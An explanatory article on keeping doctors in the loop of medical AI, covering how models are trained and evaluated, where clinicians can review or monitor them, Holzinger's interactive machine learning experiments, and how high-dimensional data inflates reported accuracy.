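# The doctor in the loop: why clinicians are kept involved in medical AI, and whether it works

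## What does it mean to keep a doctor in the loop?

A medical AI system has a doctor in the loop when a doctor takes part in its training or its decisions, or monitors its performance. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) requires a licensed physician to review every AI output before it affects a patient's care. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) quotes John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, as saying that "physicians have to be in the loop". It also reports the opposite view from an opinion piece published in *JAMA* the same week, which argues that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at tasks such as diagnosis, and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse.

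People who disagree about keeping a doctor in the loop often have different jobs in mind for the doctor. Telling those jobs apart requires some knowledge of how medical AI systems are developed.

### From labelled examples to a new patient

Most of these systems use machine learning, in which an algorithm learns to recognise a disease from examples rather than from rules written by engineers. Suppose a hospital wants a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. It collects 50,000 old X-rays, and its radiologists give each one a label, either "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". In the standard account, given in *Interactive machine learning for health informatics* (Holzinger, 2016), the algorithm uses these labelled inputs to learn a mapping from input to output. Computer scientists call this supervised learning.

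In deep learning the mapping is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations arranged in layers, with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out more or less random, so the outputs are useless at first. During training, the network receives an X-ray and outputs a probability of pneumonia, say 0.3. The radiologist labeled this X-ray "pneumonia", which counts as 1. A formula turns the gap between 0.3 and 1 into an error score, and calculus shows which way to nudge each parameter to reduce the score. The software makes these changes, moves on to the next few X-rays, and goes through the whole collection many times.

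Nobody gives the network a description of pneumonia. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues explain in *Clinical AI in Radiology* (2026) that the most common image networks scan a picture with small filters, which pick up local patterns such as edges and textures. They add that developers often start with a network already trained on everyday photographs, because labelled medical images are scarce.

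The engineers then test the model on X-rays held back from training. If they are satisfied with the results, they usually freeze the parameters and install the model. It then calculates a probability from each new patient's X-ray, and a threshold turns that probability into a yes or a no. The model doesn't learn from these patients unless somebody trains it again.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained differently. It first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The right answers are already in the text, so no doctor has to label anything at this stage. Developers then refine the model, often using human ratings of its replies. Users steer it with written instructions, or prompts. Hartsock and colleagues describe how one general model can be prompted to put a radiology report into a standard format, pull findings out of a patient's notes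 or answer a question about them, and how related models take images as well as text.

A doctor checking the X-ray model has to judge only whether its answer to one fixed question is right or wrong. A language model produces free text on almost any subject, and a doctor checking one of its summaries may find the first four sentences accurate and the fifth wrong.

### Two ways of being wrong

Suppose the hospital tests its X-ray model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia and 900 do not. The model flags 90 of the 100 patients with pneumonia and misses 10. Its **sensitivity**, the share of patients with pneumonia that it flags, is 90%. It clears 720 of the 900 patients without pneumonia and wrongly flags the other 180. Its **specificity**, the share of patients without pneumonia that it clears, is 80%.

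Both figures are necessary because overall accuracy can be misleading. This model is right about 810 patients in 1,000, or 81%. A program that answered "no pneumonia" every time would be right about 90%, with a sensitivity of zero. Of the 270 patients this model flags, only 90 have pneumonia, so a radiologist who follows up the flags will find it in one patient out of three. The hospital can lower the threshold to catch more of the sick patients, but the model will then flag more healthy ones too.

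### Where the doctor can stand

**Involvement in training** comes earliest. In the pneumonia case the radiologists supply labels, but they could also outline the diseased area on each image, tell the engineers which X-rays to discard, or correct the model's answers between rounds of training. *Content-Based Retrieval from Medical Image Databases* (Brodley, Kak and colleagues, 1999) describes an early example, a system that finds past lung scans resembling a new one. The software of the time could not locate diseased regions with blurred borders, though radiologists saw them easily, so a radiologist outlined the regions, which took a few seconds per image. The computer then calculated 125 measurements for each image, and a learning algorithm identified which of them best separated one disease from another.

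**Review of decisions** comes after installation. When the model flags a patient's X-ray, a radiologist looks at the flag and the image, then accepts or rejects the finding before anyone prescribes an antibiotic. With language models, review means reading and editing. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* describes Symptio, a system that takes patients' histories in outpatient care and produces a draft for the physician to validate, correct or reject.

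A well-known weakness of review is **automation bias**, which *Augmentation or erosion* defines as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation. In a hospital, a model might output "no pneumonia" for an image with a faint shadow at the base of the left lung, and a radiologist who would have stopped at that shadow last year might sign the report. Although she was in the loop, she added nothing in the one case where the patient needed her. Measuring how often this happens requires trials of doctors working with AI.

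The third place is **monitoring**, where the doctor looks at many patients together. For example, the head of radiology might compare the model's answers each month with the diagnoses that patients eventually received, and switch the model off if its performance has deteriorated. This can happen even if nobody changes the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists reasons, including changes in the patient population, in clinical practice and in the hospital's devices. A new X-ray machine might be enough. The same review lists what a hospital should track: performance in subgroups of patients, missing data, how often clinicians override the system, and calibration (for example, whether about 80% of patients given an 80% probability of having the disease actually have it).

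Hospitals often have to wait to find out whether a model's predictions were right. *Validation is not enough* gives the example of a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Confirming which patients had sepsis typically takes days or weeks, because it depends on billing codes or on someone rereading the charts. In the meantime, staff can track measures that don't depend on a confirmed diagnosis, such as how often the alarm goes off.

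Doctors who review individual cases may not notice when a model is failing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 physicians and final-year medical students a heart-sound model that grew steadily worse, and only six of them reported the decline without prompting. The result is only suggestive, because participants worked through 40 recordings in a laboratory rather than a clinic. Still, Schlicker and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a hospital or developer with tools for tracking thousands of cases is better placed to see a pattern than a physician treating patients under time pressure. Monitoring may need a doctor's judgment, but the doctor treating the patient may not be the right person to do it.

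An **autonomous system** is one whose output takes effect for a patient without a doctor reviewing it first. If the hospital lets its model file every "no pneumonia" X-ray as normal without a radiologist looking at it, the model is autonomous for those X-rays, even if radiologists labelled all 50,000 training images and the head of radiology reads the monthly figures. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) makes the same distinction between a human in the loop, where the system cannot act until a person takes part, and a human *on* the loop, where the system acts while a person watches and may step in.

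Not everyone uses "autonomous" so narrowly. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which guides the wording of the codes for medical services in the United States, applies the word to any software that reaches a clinical interpretation by itself, and then distinguishes three levels:

- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must implement or reject it. In the terms above this is plain review of decisions.
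- At Level II the software gives notice of an action, and the physician has a reasonable chance to stop it. If nobody reacts, the action goes ahead, so this is an autonomous system with a veto attached.
- At Level III the software starts the action itself, and physicians check its performance, typically over many interventions. This is monitoring.

The association classifies software by its output and by what that output does in a patient's care, regardless of how much doctors contributed to building it.

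### How the phrase changed its meaning

Brodley and colleagues called their lung-scan system a "physician-in-the-loop" approach in the 1990s. A group of Austrian researchers, including the security specialist Peter Kieseberg and the computer scientist Andreas Holzinger, popularized the phrase "doctor in the loop". They set out the concept in a 2015 conference paper and expanded it in *A tamper-proof audit and control system for the doctor in the loop* (Kieseberg, Malle and colleagues, 2016), which describes the doctor as an authority inside a cycle. She gives the system patients' data, the results and side effects of their treatments, and her own knowledge. Algorithms search this material for better treatments and return advice to her. She also "sanity-checks" results and sends corrections, so the original idea included some review as well as teaching.

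Kieseberg and colleagues set out to solve a problem of blame. The doctor remains responsible for the treatment but loses control over the process that suggests it, and after a bad outcome someone may be tempted to alter the records. Their remedy was a database in which every entry carries a code calculated partly from the previous entry's code, so later tampering breaks the chain from that point on. In a shorter article on the same idea, Kieseberg, Weippl and Holzinger asked who is responsible for a result that combines a doctor's knowledge with an algorithm, and said that no guidelines existed.

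Other work by the group emphasized teaching the machine. *Towards Interactive Recommender Systems with the Doctor-in-the-Loop* (Holzinger, Valdez and Ziefle, 2016) describes the doctor as an expert "involved in the learning phase", whose judgment helps an algorithm solve problems too hard for it alone. Holzinger's own 2016 paper makes the general case for this kind of participation.

Ten years later the usual meaning is different. The World Medical Association defines "Physician-in-the-Loop" as a physician reviewing outputs and keeping final authority over them. In the same statement, it calls for physicians to take part in developing AI tools and for monitoring after installation, but as separate duties under separate headings. It also accepts, in the preamble, that AI may work independently on specific, well-defined tasks under human accountability, which is hard to reconcile with a definition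 that covers *all* outputs. We can only guess why the meaning changed, but it is probably because most doctors did not help build the AI tools they use. They get a finished product from a company, and its output is the first thing about it they can change.

### Two claims

So someone who says that medicine needs a doctor in the loop may be claiming either of two things:

1. A model needs doctors' knowledge while engineers are building it; without that knowledge it will learn badly.
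2. A doctor must review each decision that the finished model makes.

Even if medicine is too subtle for a machine to learn alone, it does not follow that a doctor should review the machine's decisions. The first claim concerns what goes into the model, and researchers can test it by comparing models built with and without doctors' help. Testing the second means comparing patients' results with and without the review, because that claim concerns what happens when a particular doctor looks at a particular output.

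The pneumonia model shows that the two claims are separate. Radiologists labelled every training image, so we can grant the first claim, but that has no bearing on whether it is worth having a radiologist review the model's results. Suppose a radiologist reviews all 1,000 test patients. She catches 6 of the 10 pneumonias that the model missed but wrongly rejects 8 of the 90 that it found, so sensitivity drops from 90% to 88%. She also clears 100 of the 180 false alarms and raises no new ones, so specificity rises from 80% to 91%. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed pneumonia is than a needless antibiotic, and on how good this radiologist is at spotting this model's errors.

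The second claim can also be true when the first is false. Engineers could train a model on laboratory results or survival records, without any labels from doctors, and a hospital might still have good reasons to check each output.

One argument would connect the two claims, but it needs the extra premise that some of what doctors know cannot go into a model at all. Holzinger observes that doctors can often diagnose very reliably without being able to state the rules they follow. He hoped that algorithms could learn such knowledge by interacting with doctors. If they cannot, or if nobody recorded a relevant fact about the patient, the doctor has to supply what is missing when the decision is made, because training would have been too early. The premise may well hold for only some decisions. It is more convincing for choosing a treatment that an elderly patient can tolerate than for a yes-or-no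 reading of a chest X-ray.

Another argument for review concerns who should answer to the patient, and has little to do with accuracy. The World Medical Association holds that final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy must always lie with the physician. Someone who takes that view could want a doctor to sign off even where doing so catches no errors, so measurements of sensitivity and specificity will not settle the matter.

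## What did Holzinger argue, and what did his experiments show?

Andreas Holzinger made his case in two main papers. In the first, from 2016, he argued that doctors should sometimes take part while a model is learning. In the second, from 2017, he and three co-authors argued that doctors must be able to find out how a finished system reached a decision. He and his colleagues also tested the idea, several times on a puzzle about finding short routes and once on hospital records.

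### Four ways to train a model

By interactive machine learning Holzinger means algorithms that exchange information with agents and can use the exchange to improve the way they learn. An agent here is anything that acts and responds, and it may be a person. To show what is new about this, he compares four training pipelines, which he labels A to D. Applied to the hospital's pneumonia model, they would look like this:

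- In pipeline A, unsupervised learning, the algorithm receives X-rays without labels and sorts them into groups by itself.
- In pipeline B, supervised learning, radiologists label the X-rays beforehand, or choose which features of them the algorithm should use.
- In pipeline C, semi-supervised learning, radiologists label a few hundred X-rays, and the algorithm labels the rest according to how similar they are to those.
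- In pipeline D, interactive learning, a radiologist steps in while the algorithm is learning. She might tell it, for instance, that two X-rays it treats as similar show different diseases.

An expert can check the results at the end of any of these pipelines, but only pipeline D lets the expert take part during the learning. The radiologists who labelled 50,000 X-rays were working in pipeline B, which is not interactive learning by Holzinger's definition.

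Holzinger takes one example of pipeline D from Awasthi, Balcan and Voevodski, who studied programs for grouping data. The user reviews the program's proposed groups and asks it to split one or merge two. The program changes only those groups, and the process repeats until the user is satisfied. Holzinger also cites Fürnkranz and colleagues, who used a simulation of cancer treatment to show that an algorithm can learn from comparisons instead of scores. This suits medicine, because doctors can often say which of two treatments is better even when they could not give either a mark out of 100.

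### Rare diseases and hard problems

Holzinger's main reason for wanting doctors in pipeline D is that automatic learning needs many examples, and in medicine there often aren't enough. He mentions CADASIL, an inherited disease of the brain's small arteries that causes strokes. He puts its prevalence at 5 in 100,000, which would mean about 4,000 people in a country of 80 million, and perhaps 25 in the area of a hospital that serves half a million. Doctors, he says, can learn patterns from relatively few cases, partly by applying what they know from other situations. But he reports no model of CADASIL, with or without a doctor's help, so the example doesn't show whether involving doctors makes up for the shortage of cases.

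He then describes three tasks in which the trouble is the number of possible answers.

Subspace clustering finds groups of patients who may be similar in only a few of the many things measured. Which grouping is useful depends on who is using it. Holzinger compares this to sorting the cars in a showroom, where a technician might go by engine size and a mother of three by luggage space.

In protein folding, a chain of amino acids takes on its shape. Holzinger cites a proof that one method of predicting the shape, finding the chain's best fit onto a known structure, is NP-hard, which places it in a class of very hard computing problems. He points to Foldit, an online game in which crowds of players search for good structures.

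A hospital that wants to share patient records can anonymise them by blurring details, such as replacing exact ages with age bands, until every record is identical to at least *k* − 1 others. More blurring makes patients harder to recognise but the records less useful for research. Finding the best compromise is again NP-hard. How much blurring is enough also depends on what an attacker already knows, and Holzinger thinks a person familiar with the local population is best placed to judge that.

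Grouping patients is the only one of these tasks that clearly needs a doctor. Foldit players don't need medical training, and a hospital's privacy officer may understand attackers better than a physician does.

Holzinger acknowledged that there was "little quantitative evidence" that interactive algorithms are effective or efficient, and practically none on how the interaction improves them. He also noted that people are subjective, and that other researchers can copy an algorithm but not the person who guided it, which makes experiments hard to repeat. He suspected that automatic methods dominated the field partly because researchers can evaluate them more easily and so publish sooner. Support for some methods has grown since then. Lazaros and colleagues describe two as well-developed fields with a wealth of research: active learning, in which the algorithm picks the examples it wants a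 person to label, and learning from human feedback, which developers use to refine chatbots.

He also treated the doctor's role as temporary. He wrote that the ultimate goal is algorithms that learn without a human in the loop, but he thought this unlikely in medicine in the near future.

### Retracing a decision

Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017), in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, list five things that a machine must do to reach "usable intelligence":

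1. learn from prior data;
2. extract knowledge from them;
3. generalise, which means coping with cases it has not met before;
4. fight the curse of dimensionality, the growth in the data it needs as the number of measured variables rises;
5. disentangle the explanatory factors, the separate causes (such as disease, age or scanner type) that together produce the data.

They add another challenge, interpreting the data in context, which they consider still unsolved. A heart rate of 120, for example, means something different in a patient with a fever than in one who has just run up the stairs.

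These are all requirements for the machine, not the doctor, and the same paper calls autonomous learning the grand goal of AI. Doctors come in when somebody has to use the results. Holzinger and colleagues want doctors to be able to retrace any decision on demand, though they do not ask for an explanation of every output. They say that this must hold even where a system overrules the doctor. This is a weaker demand than having doctors review decisions, because a doctor who can retrace every decision may in practice retrace one in a thousand.

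The demand also fits poorly with Holzinger's remark that doctors often diagnose reliably without being able to state their rules. Holzinger and colleagues concede that experts are sometimes unable or unwilling to explain themselves, so they are holding machines to a standard that many doctors fail to meet. The stricter standard may be justified because a faulty model can repeat its error in every hospital that installs it, while one doctor's blind spot affects only her own patients.

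### The argument in steps

Taken together, the two papers support something like the following argument.

1. An algorithm that learns without human help needs many examples.
2. For many medical questions there are few examples, and the data have many variables, gaps and errors.
3. Some medical problems also have too many possible answers for a computer to check them all.
4. Doctors can learn from few cases, understand the context and spot promising answers, often without being able to say how.
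5. An algorithm can acquire some of this ability if a doctor interacts with it while it learns.
6. So, until algorithms can manage alone, some medical systems will learn better with a doctor involved in training.
7. Doctors who work with a system need to be able to retrace its decisions on request.
8. Many of the best-performing models do not allow this.
9. So medicine needs systems whose decisions doctors can retrace.

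Step 6 is a modest version of the claim that a model needs doctors' knowledge while engineers are building it. Nothing in the list implies that a doctor must review each decision.

Even if steps 1 to 4 are true, step 6 does not follow unless step 5 is also true. A doctor's interventions might be too few, too slow or too inconsistent to teach an algorithm anything. Most of the group's experiments concern step 5.

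### Steering artificial ants

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a map once and returns to the start. One way of finding good routes, ant colony optimisation, imitates the scent trails of real ants. Virtual ants each build a complete route, city by city. At each step an ant chooses at random among the cities it has not yet visited, but the odds are unequal. Each city gets a weight:

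weight = pheromone on the road × (1 / distance)^β

Pheromone is the virtual scent, and β is a fixed number that sets how much distance matters. After each round, the program adds pheromone to the roads on good routes and lets some of the rest evaporate, so later ants tend to follow those roads.

Suppose an ant has two cities left, one 10 km away and the other 20 km, with equal pheromone on both roads and β set to 2. The weights are 1/100 and 1/400, so the ant goes to the nearer city 80% of the time. If a person multiplies the pheromone on the longer road by 5, its weight rises to 5/400, and the ant takes that road 56% of the time but can still take the shorter one.

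In *Towards interactive Machine Learning (iML)*, Holzinger, Plass and colleagues (2016) let a user pause the program and adjust the pheromone by hand. They used a standard map of 14 cities in Burma. With 20 ants and 250 rounds, the program alone was unlikely to find the shortest route, and it did better with 40 ants and 500 rounds. When a person stepped in four times, adding pheromone to the road between cities 1 and 10 and removing it from the surrounding roads, 20 ants had a high chance of finding the shortest route within 250 rounds.

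Holzinger and colleagues do not report how many people took part or how many runs they made. A bigger problem is that researchers already knew the best route for this map, which includes the road from 1 to 10. The example shows that a correct hint helps the ants, but not that a person could have come up with it.

A year later, in *A glass-box interactive machine learning approach for solving NP-hard problems*, Holzinger, Plass and colleagues (2017) replaced the pheromone control with direct instructions, so that a user could not flood the map with pheromone. The user might tell ants in city C to go to B half the time and to E a tenth of the time. In the remaining 40% of cases, the ant chooses between A and D by its usual rule. If that rule gave A 30% and D 10% when all four cities were available, the program rescales those chances to 75% and 25%. They conclude that human interaction can improve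 existing methods, but they report no route lengths or number of participants, so the paper is better read as a design than as an experiment.

The group's most informative test was a computer game called Traveling Snakesman. The player steers a snake to eat all the apples on the screen as fast as possible, and each apple represents a city. Whenever the snake eats one, the program multiplies by 5 the pheromone on the road the snake just took and runs five more rounds of the ant algorithm. The players wanted to finish quickly and did not realise they were guiding the algorithm. Twenty-six students played 95 games on three maps, and for every game the researchers also ran the algorithm without a player.

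| Map | Average route, ants alone (millions of units) | Average route, ants with a player (millions of units) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 | 4.38 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 36.28 | 35.84 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 44.25 | 43.23 | 2.3% |

The difference is small but probably not luck (p < 0.001), although the calculation treats the games as independent when most students must have played several. The ants also found shorter routes with the players' help than the players found on their own. So the combination beat both the person and the program, which supports step 5.

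The experiment would be stronger support if the researchers had also tested hints from a computer. Holzinger and colleagues cite Best and Simon's finding that most moves people make on such maps are to the nearest point, which a one-line program can also do. The students may have contributed an overview of the map that no simple rule could match, or any sensible route might have helped the ants just as much. The researchers also chose to multiply by 5 after finding that multiplying by 2 had no significant effect and that larger numbers made results worse, so part of the benefit may come from having picked the setting that looked best.

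Even a perfect version of this experiment would still differ greatly from medical practice. Nothing the ants learn about one map carries over to the next, whereas a diagnostic model is useful only if it works on new patients. The players needed no expert knowledge. A flat map also suits human eyesight unusually well, while Holzinger's medical examples involve data with far more than two dimensions.

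### The aneurysm study

Only one of the studies used medical data. In *Interactive knowledge discovery with the doctor-in-the-loop* (2016), Girardi, Küng and colleagues, including Holzinger, worked with a hospital in Linz, Austria, on brain aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls that can be fatal if they burst. The hospital's registry covered 1,032 aneurysms in 774 patients, and 397 of the aneurysms had ruptured.

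Girardi and colleagues wanted doctors to do the data analysis themselves. In most projects of this kind, a data analyst does it and consults doctors along the way. The doctors picked the variables they thought relevant. The software then prepared the data, trained five types of model in various configurations, and returned the best area under the ROC curve (AUC) for each type. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen ruptured aneurysm above a randomly chosen unruptured one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

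The doctors' first set of variables produced near-perfect AUCs, between 0.984 and 0.994, but one of the variables effectively contained the answer. It recorded how the patient had first come to the hospital, and one of its possible values was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, the bleeding around the brain that a ruptured aneurysm causes. Without that variable the AUCs fell to between 0.776 and 0.814, and adding the patient's sex hardly changed them. A second tool, which drew similar aneurysms close together on a screen, showed that ruptures were concentrated at one artery, which doctors already knew was dangerous. Girardi and colleagues had set out to check their software against established knowledge, so on their own terms this was a success.

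The haemorrhage variable illustrates why medical knowledge matters, since a program built to maximise its score would not treat an AUC of 0.99 as a warning sign. But the doctors had selected that variable themselves, and a careful analyst might also have noticed the problem. The study had no comparison group of analysts working without doctors, so nobody knows which team would have done better.

Academia Europaea's *Andreas Holzinger*, a list of his selected publications, describes the study as a "clinical proof-of-concept". That description is generous, because the models separated aneurysms that had already burst from ones that had not, but did not forecast which would burst, and no doctor used them to treat anyone. It is also doubtful that the learning was interactive by Holzinger's definition, since the doctors chose variables before each run and judged the results afterwards, which is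 pipeline B. People did intervene during the learning in the ant experiments, but those did not involve medicine. Neither line of work measured a diagnosis, a treatment or a patient's recovery.

### Does a person make an NP-hard problem easier?

Holzinger's boldest claim is that a doctor in the loop can help to solve problems "which otherwise would remain NP-hard".

Computer scientists judge a problem's difficulty by how fast the work of solving it grows with its size in the worst case. In the travelling salesman problem, 14 cities allow about 3.1 billion round trips, counting a route and its reverse as one. With 30 cities, the number of trips has 31 digits. A program does not have to check every trip, but hardly anyone expects to find a method that solves every possible map in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of cities, such as its square or cube. The problem is NP-hard,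 meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, a large family of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. A fast method for all maps would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

NP-hardness therefore describes the problem as a whole, and a particular map may still be easy. If the cities lie in a circle, anyone can see that the shortest route follows the circle.

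Suppose a person looks at the Burma map and says, correctly, that the best route uses the road between cities 1 and 10. Only 479 million of the 3.1 billion routes use that road, so her hint eliminates 85% of them. On a map of 30 cities, one correct hint eliminates 93% of the routes, but the number that remain still has 30 digits. In general, a hint like this cuts the number of routes for *n* cities from (*n* − 1)!/2 to (*n* − 2)!, where the exclamation mark means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to that number. The smaller number still grows very quickly with *n*. To keep it manageable, she would have to give more and more hints as the maps got bigger, and all of them would have to be right. If she could do that quickly for every map, she would have solved the hard problem herself.

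People are quite good at small versions of the puzzle. Holzinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Acuña and Parada in which 28 people tackled 28 maps, with as many attempts as they liked. Their routes improved, and from one attempt to the next they were more likely to keep roads that belonged to the best route than roads that did not, though this ability faded after too many attempts. Holzinger and colleagues estimate that people can steer the ants by intuition for about 10 to 150 cities, but beyond that can no longer take in the whole map. Much larger problems, such as the tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that the same paper mentions, need computers.

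A good hint from a person can save a lot of time on a particular map, as a good rule of thumb in a program can, but the problem remains NP-hard. Elsewhere Holzinger says more cautiously that human experience can help to solve such problems efficiently "or at least optimize them acceptably for a human end-user". That claim is believable, and it is enough for a hospital, because people treating patients don't need proof that their grouping is the best possible one.

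### Protein folding after AlphaFold

Protein folding was the most ambitious of Holzinger's examples, and later work has tested it. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's neural network, competed in an international contest to predict the shapes of proteins whose structures were not yet public. For many of them, its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. It had learned from structures that scientists had determined in laboratories over several decades and from the sequences of related proteins. No one guided it step by step during training the way Foldit's players adjust a protein's shape.

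This counts heavily against protein folding as a case for pipeline D, but AlphaFold still relied on human knowledge. The laboratory structures served as the right answers, as radiologists' labels do for X-rays, and DeepMind's researchers built what they knew about proteins into the network's design. In Holzinger's scheme, AlphaFold belongs mainly to pipeline B. It also did not overturn the proof of NP-hardness, because a program can do very well on natural proteins without being able to handle every possible chain of amino acids.

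How much this matters for medicine depends on how much data is available. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 known protein structures, but there is no comparable archive for the rare disease CADASIL. With plenty of good examples, a machine may not need an expert's guidance during training, even for a problem that seems intractable in theory. Holzinger's argument from rare diseases still holds, but his argument from hard problems is much weaker than it seemed in 2016.

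### A different worry

In 2016 Holzinger wanted people in the loop because machines were too weak to learn some things alone. His 2024 editorial with Kurt Zatloukal and Heimo Müller, *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, raises almost the opposite concern, that AI might "outpace human comprehension". They concede that "complete oversight may no longer be viable in certain contexts", but believe that well-chosen interventions, cooperation between people and AI, and trustworthy design can still preserve accountability and safety. This is an opinion about AI in the life sciences generally, not a finding about patients, but it is notable because Holzinger helped to popularize the doctor in the loop.

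Holzinger still favors designing systems around the people who use them. *Integrating AI into clinical practice* (Plass, Holzinger and colleagues, 2026) examines the design requirements for AI in next-generation sequencing, the high-speed reading of DNA.

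## Does high-dimensional medical data call for a doctor's knowledge?

Holzinger's case for involving doctors in training algorithms relies partly on the curse of dimensionality. The more variables a hospital measures for each patient, the more patients an algorithm needs to learn reliably. Each variable, such as age, blood pressure or the brightness of one pixel, is a dimension. This problem has led many medical researchers to report overly optimistic results. It is less clear that doctors are the remedy, because statisticians and large collections of unlabelled data can also help.

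### Similar patients become hard to find

One way to predict what will happen to a patient is to look at what happened to similar patients. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 people and wants to find the 1% most like a new patient. If it compares them only by age, and their ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, it will find those 100 people within a span of one year.

With three variables the patients fill a cube, and with *d* variables they fill a *d*-dimensional cube. A smaller cube with edge *s* takes up *s*^*d* of the space, so it holds about that share of the patients. To hold 1% of them, it needs an edge of

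*s* = 0.01^(1/*d*)

| Number of variables (*d*) | Edge needed to hold 1% of patients |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.955 |

With ten variables, the 100 "similar" patients may differ in age by 63 years, and by an equally large share of the range on every other variable. With 100 variables, they cover almost the whole range of each. Collecting more records narrows these ranges very slowly. If the hospital divides each variable into ten bands and wants one patient for every combination, it needs 10 patients for one variable and ten billion for ten variables, more than the world's population.

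*Precision medicine and the cursed dimensions* (Barbour, 2019) describes the same effect in patients, few of whom are close to average on many measurements at once. If 80% of people are near the average on each of 20 unrelated measurements, only about 1% are near it on all 20.

Distances between patients also become less informative as variables are added. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved that, under broad conditions, the distance from a new point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest one as the number of variables, *d*, grows. The squared distance between two patients is a sum with one term for each variable. If the variables are unrelated, the average of that sum grows in proportion to *d*, but its typical spread grows only in proportion to √*d*, because large differences on some variables offset small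 ones on others. The spread therefore shrinks relative to the average, in proportion to 1/√*d*. In the evenly filled cube with 100 variables, about 95% of pairs of points are within 12% of the average distance.

In a simulation with a million points, Beyer and colleagues found that the farthest point was roughly ten million times as far away as the nearest with one variable, but only four times as far with 20 variables. When distances are this similar, a small measurement error may change which patient is nearest.

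### Many variables and few patients produce false patterns

If a coin is tossed for each of ten people, five with a disease and five without, the chance that it lands heads for exactly the five who are ill is 1 in 1,024. With 22,277 coins, each tossed once per person, about 22 will match the diagnosis perfectly by chance.

The number 22,277 comes from a real data set of gene activity in the blood of 59 people, 40 of them with Parkinson's disease. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) used it to measure how much a common mistake affects results. They tested their models by cross-validation, which means splitting the people into groups and testing on each group in turn after training on the others. In the faulty version, they used all 59 people to pick the 50 measurements that best separated patients from healthy people, and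 then made the split. The AUC was 0.998, which is almost perfect. When they picked the 50 afresh inside each training set, so that the test group had no influence on the choice, the AUC was 0.711 with the same people, splits and type of model.

Repeated measurements can hide how small a data set is. Datta and Miranda Soberanis also tested a model on 195 voice recordings, which came from only 32 people. The AUC was 0.892 when the same person's recordings could appear in both the training and test data, and 0.693 when they could not.

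In *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality*, Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2021) plotted the accuracy of 51 published models that detect Alzheimer's disease or other cognitive impairment from speech. Accuracy fell as the number of participants rose. More data should make a model better, so the small studies likely overstated their models' accuracy. Berisha and colleagues suggest that small studies give erratic results, that researchers tend to publish the results that happen to be high, and that some researchers had used their test data while building the model.

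In an experiment on diagnosing depression from brain scans, accuracy ranged from 51% to 79% with test sets of 100 people and from 35% to 95% with test sets of 20. High dimensionality only partly explains this spread, since even a model with a single variable that is right 65% of the time will usually score between 45% and 85% on 20 patients. Thousands of variables make the problem worse because they give researchers thousands of chances to find a model that scores well by luck.

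The fault is still common. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026) reviewed 264 studies and found a median accuracy of 95.3% among those that reported one. Only 20 of the studies had tested a model on people from another cohort, site or data set. Ten of those allowed a direct comparison, and the model did worse on the outside data in eight. Accuracy again declined with sample size, but only weakly (correlation −0.22). The correlation was stronger in studies that relied on cross-validation (−0.38) and nearly absent in those that set aside one test group, which suggests that much of the problem lies in how researchers test their models. The gap is wider in psychiatric brain imaging. According to *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (2026), small studies have reported accuracies as high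 as 95%, while large studies of the same question get 60–65%.

### What a doctor can supply

**Choosing variables.** If a doctor can say that only 5 of 100 variables matter, the edge of the cube falls from 0.955 to 0.40. That is a big improvement, but 40% of the range is still a loose definition of "similar". Berisha and colleagues recommend this approach for small data sets. To detect cognitive decline from speech, for instance, they would start with a few features that theory links to decline, such as more pauses and a smaller vocabulary, instead of hundreds of acoustic measurements. They would also drop features that vary a lot from day to day in people whose health has not changed.

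A doctor can write the list before anyone looks at the results, which rules out the mistake behind the AUC of 0.998. But if the doctor leaves out something important, the model cannot recover it. Medical knowledge also doesn't guarantee a good model. Dwarampudi, Purks and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Framework for Bias-Resistant Machine Learning on Small-Sample Neuroimaging Data*, combined features based on domain knowledge with strict testing to predict how deep brain stimulation affects patients' thinking. Their balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers in each class) was 0.66, which is modest but probably not inflated.

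An algorithm can also shorten the list without a doctor's help. Datta and Miranda Soberanis had a program choose 50 of the 22,277 blood measurements, using only the training data each time, and their model reached an AUC of 0.811. A model with 1,000 measurements, also chosen without a doctor, reached 0.844, but with 59 people the difference could easily be chance.

Holzinger wanted experts to be able to influence the distance measure, which an algorithm uses to judge similarity, while the algorithm is learning, because what counts as similar depends on who is judging and why. Suppose a doctor is looking for past patients to guide the dose of a drug that the kidneys remove from the body. On scales from 0 to 1, patient A differs from the new patient by 0.1 in kidney function and 0.5 in height. Patient B differs by 0.4 in kidney function and 0.1 in height. The distances are √(0.1² + 0.5²) =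 0.51 for A and √(0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.41 for B, so the program selects B as the closer match. If the doctor has the program multiply the squared difference in kidney function by four, the distances become 0.54 for A and 0.81 for B, and the program selects A, who is the better guide to the dose.

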